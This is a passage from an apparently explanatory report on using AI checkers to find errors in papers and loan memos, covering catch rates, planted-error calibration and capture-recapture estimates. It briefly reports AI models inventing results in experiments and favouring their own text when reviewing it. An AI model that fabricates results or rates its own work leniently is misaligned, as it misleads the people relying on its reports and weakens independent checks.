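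One common mistake was to report something as missing when it was in the paper. Claude wrote that a study of future air pollution in China had not corrected for a known bias in climate models, but the paper described that correction and gave an equation for it. Kim and colleagues attribute such mistakes to agents losing track of long documents. Readers can often settle claims that something is missing by searching the document, so it makes sense to check those first.

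Other criticisms were accurate but unreasonable. GPT-5.2 flagged a particle physics paper for omitting internal settings that outsiders would need to reproduce the result, but researchers at CERN, the European physics laboratory, normally keep those settings within the collaboration. An AI checker might similarly flag a loan memo for omitting something that the lender's rules don't require.

Users of a public version of OpenAIReview had similar complaints. A model classed 38.5% of the 283 comments they had voted down as false alarms and 17.3% as trivial. Users voted on only 2.5% of all comments, so these figures don't measure how often the system was wrong.

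### How people compare

Human checkers miss many errors too. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about academic publishing, describes a study in which researchers planted nine major errors in each of three papers and sent the papers to more than 600 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On average, the reviewers noticed between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine errors, or about 30%. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites another study, in which reviewers found only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of medical trials.

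The difference in catch rates doesn't show that models are more than twice as good as people, because the documents and errors were different. A journal reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may also see no need to list the other seven. People may be less prone to the models' weakness with omissions. Fox and colleagues cite a test by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewing AI-drafted messages caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors.

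A checklist seems to help people for much the same reason that a list of facts helps models. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* found that trained junior researchers using a checklist-based tool identified inadequate reporting more accurately than the journals' usual process did.

### Models that review their own work

A model that reviews its own work may repeat the mistake that caused the error. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to list every acceptable answer to a task, such as finding all the words in a list that contain a double letter. The models were much better at judging a single word than at writing the full set, and they mostly erred by leaving answers out. When reviewing sets, they noticed a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. When the same model generated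 candidates and then verified them, the resulting sets were no better than its first attempt.

More reasoning can help when there is a clear rule to apply. It almost eliminated GPT-5.1's gap between judging and listing on a rule-based task, but did not improve the tests the model wrote for computer programs.

Self-review can still catch some faults, as it did with the invented results in the experiments by Kirgis and colleagues. But human reviewers flagged integrity problems in many of the papers that FARS had already checked itself. Zubeldia and colleagues also cite a finding by Panickssery and colleagues that models recognise and favour their own text. A lender can let the model correct the faults it finds, but shouldn't count this as an independent check.

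### Calibrating a checker

The published catch rates come mostly from scientific papers, so a lender needs its own figures for loan memos. It can take five old memos that its staff have already checked thoroughly, keep a clean copy of each, and plant four errors in a second copy. Suppose 12 of the 20 errors are alterations, such as a wrong total or a reversed conclusion, and eight are deletions, such as a missing condition on the loan.

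A person should choose at least some of the errors, because Nguyen and colleagues warn that errors written by a model may be the kind that models detect most easily. Someone also has to confirm that each one is an error. Deletions need particular care. Fox and colleagues had to reject 44% of their attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact was still somewhere in the note or the text no longer read naturally.

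The lender then gives the checker the altered memos and the clean copies in separate sessions, with the instructions and documents it normally uses. If the checker needs the work record to find some kinds of fault, the test should include that record. An error counts as caught only if the checker identifies what is wrong, since a vague comment about the right paragraph may be luck.

| | Planted | Caught | Catch rate |
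|---|---|---|---|
| Alterations | 12 | 11 | 92% |
| Deletions | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Total | 20 | 14 | 70% |

The Wilson formula given earlier puts the 95% interval for the total at 48% to 85%, so 20 errors give only a rough estimate. The difference between the two kinds of error is more useful, because it shows that the lender should focus its own checking on omissions.

Suppose the checker also makes 50 comments on the clean copies. Even a thoroughly checked memo may contain errors nobody has noticed, so the lender can't assume that all 50 are wrong. A person who knows the accounts judges a random sample of 25 and finds that ten are wrong. So about 20 of the 50 are probably false alarms, or four per memo.

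The lender can use the checker's catch rate to estimate how many errors remain in a new memo. If the checker catches about 70% of all errors and finds six that a person confirms, the memo probably contained eight or nine (6 / 0.7 ≈ 8.6), so two or three remain. This works only if the memo's errors resemble the planted ones. The lender should repeat the calibration whenever the checker's model or instructions change.

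### Estimating how many errors remain

Two checkers can provide a separate estimate without planted errors. Suppose they examine the same memo independently. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six of them appear on both lists, so together they have found 12 + 10 − 6 = 16 different errors.

The second checker found six of the first one's 12 errors, or half. If it catches half of all errors, its ten finds imply a total of 20. In general, if the checkers find $n_1$ and $n_2$ errors with $m$ in common, the estimated total is

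$$\hat N = \frac{n_1 n_2}{m} = \frac{12 \times 10}{6} = 20$$

That leaves about four errors that neither checker found. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The estimate is rough because the numbers are so small. If the checkers had found five errors in common, the estimated total would be 24. With seven in common, it would be about 17.

Only confirmed errors should go into the calculation. If each checker also reported two false alarms that the other didn't, the estimate would rise to 14 × 12 / 6 = 28.

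The formula assumes that an error one checker finds is no easier than average for the other to find. In practice, some errors are easy for both. Suppose a memo contains 10 easy errors, which each checker has a 90% chance of catching, and 20 hard ones, for which the chance is 10%. On average, each checker finds 9 + 2 = 11 errors, and they have 8.1 + 0.2 = 8.3 in common. The estimate is 11 × 11 / 8.3, or about 15, which is about half the true number of 30.

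More generally, if the two checkers catch shares $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ of all $N$ errors, and $c$ is the covariance between their chances of catching each error, the estimate is approximately

$$\hat N \approx N\,\frac{\bar a\,\bar b}{\bar a\,\bar b + c}$$

When both checkers tend to miss the same errors, $c$ is positive and the estimate is too low. If they specialised in different errors, $c$ could be negative and the estimate too high.

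The results from Zubeldia and colleagues allow a test of the method because the true number of errors is known. Skepthical caught 70.6% of the 177 errors in the astrophysics papers, and Claude Code, with the longest prompt, caught 61.0%. The correlation between their catches was 0.27. These figures imply that the two systems together found about 146 errors and that the overlap formula would estimate a total of about 155. Someone relying on that estimate would think about nine errors remained, when there were about 31.

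The correlation was positive for every pair of systems in that comparison, so the estimate should be treated as a minimum. Using different kinds of checker should make the estimate less misleading. In the study by Kim and colleagues, two criticisms from different AI reviewers made the same point about 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A model and a person are therefore probably a better pair of checkers than two models.

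The estimate does not include errors that neither checker can detect. If the memo also had five omissions that neither could detect, the counts would still be 12, ten and six, and the estimate would still be 20. Adding more checkers may not help, since every system in Litvak's study missed the same seven omissions. The lender can find out whether its checkers have this problem only by planting deletions. If both checkers miss all eight deletions, the estimate of 20 covers only errors in what the memo contains, and someone still has to work out what it left out.
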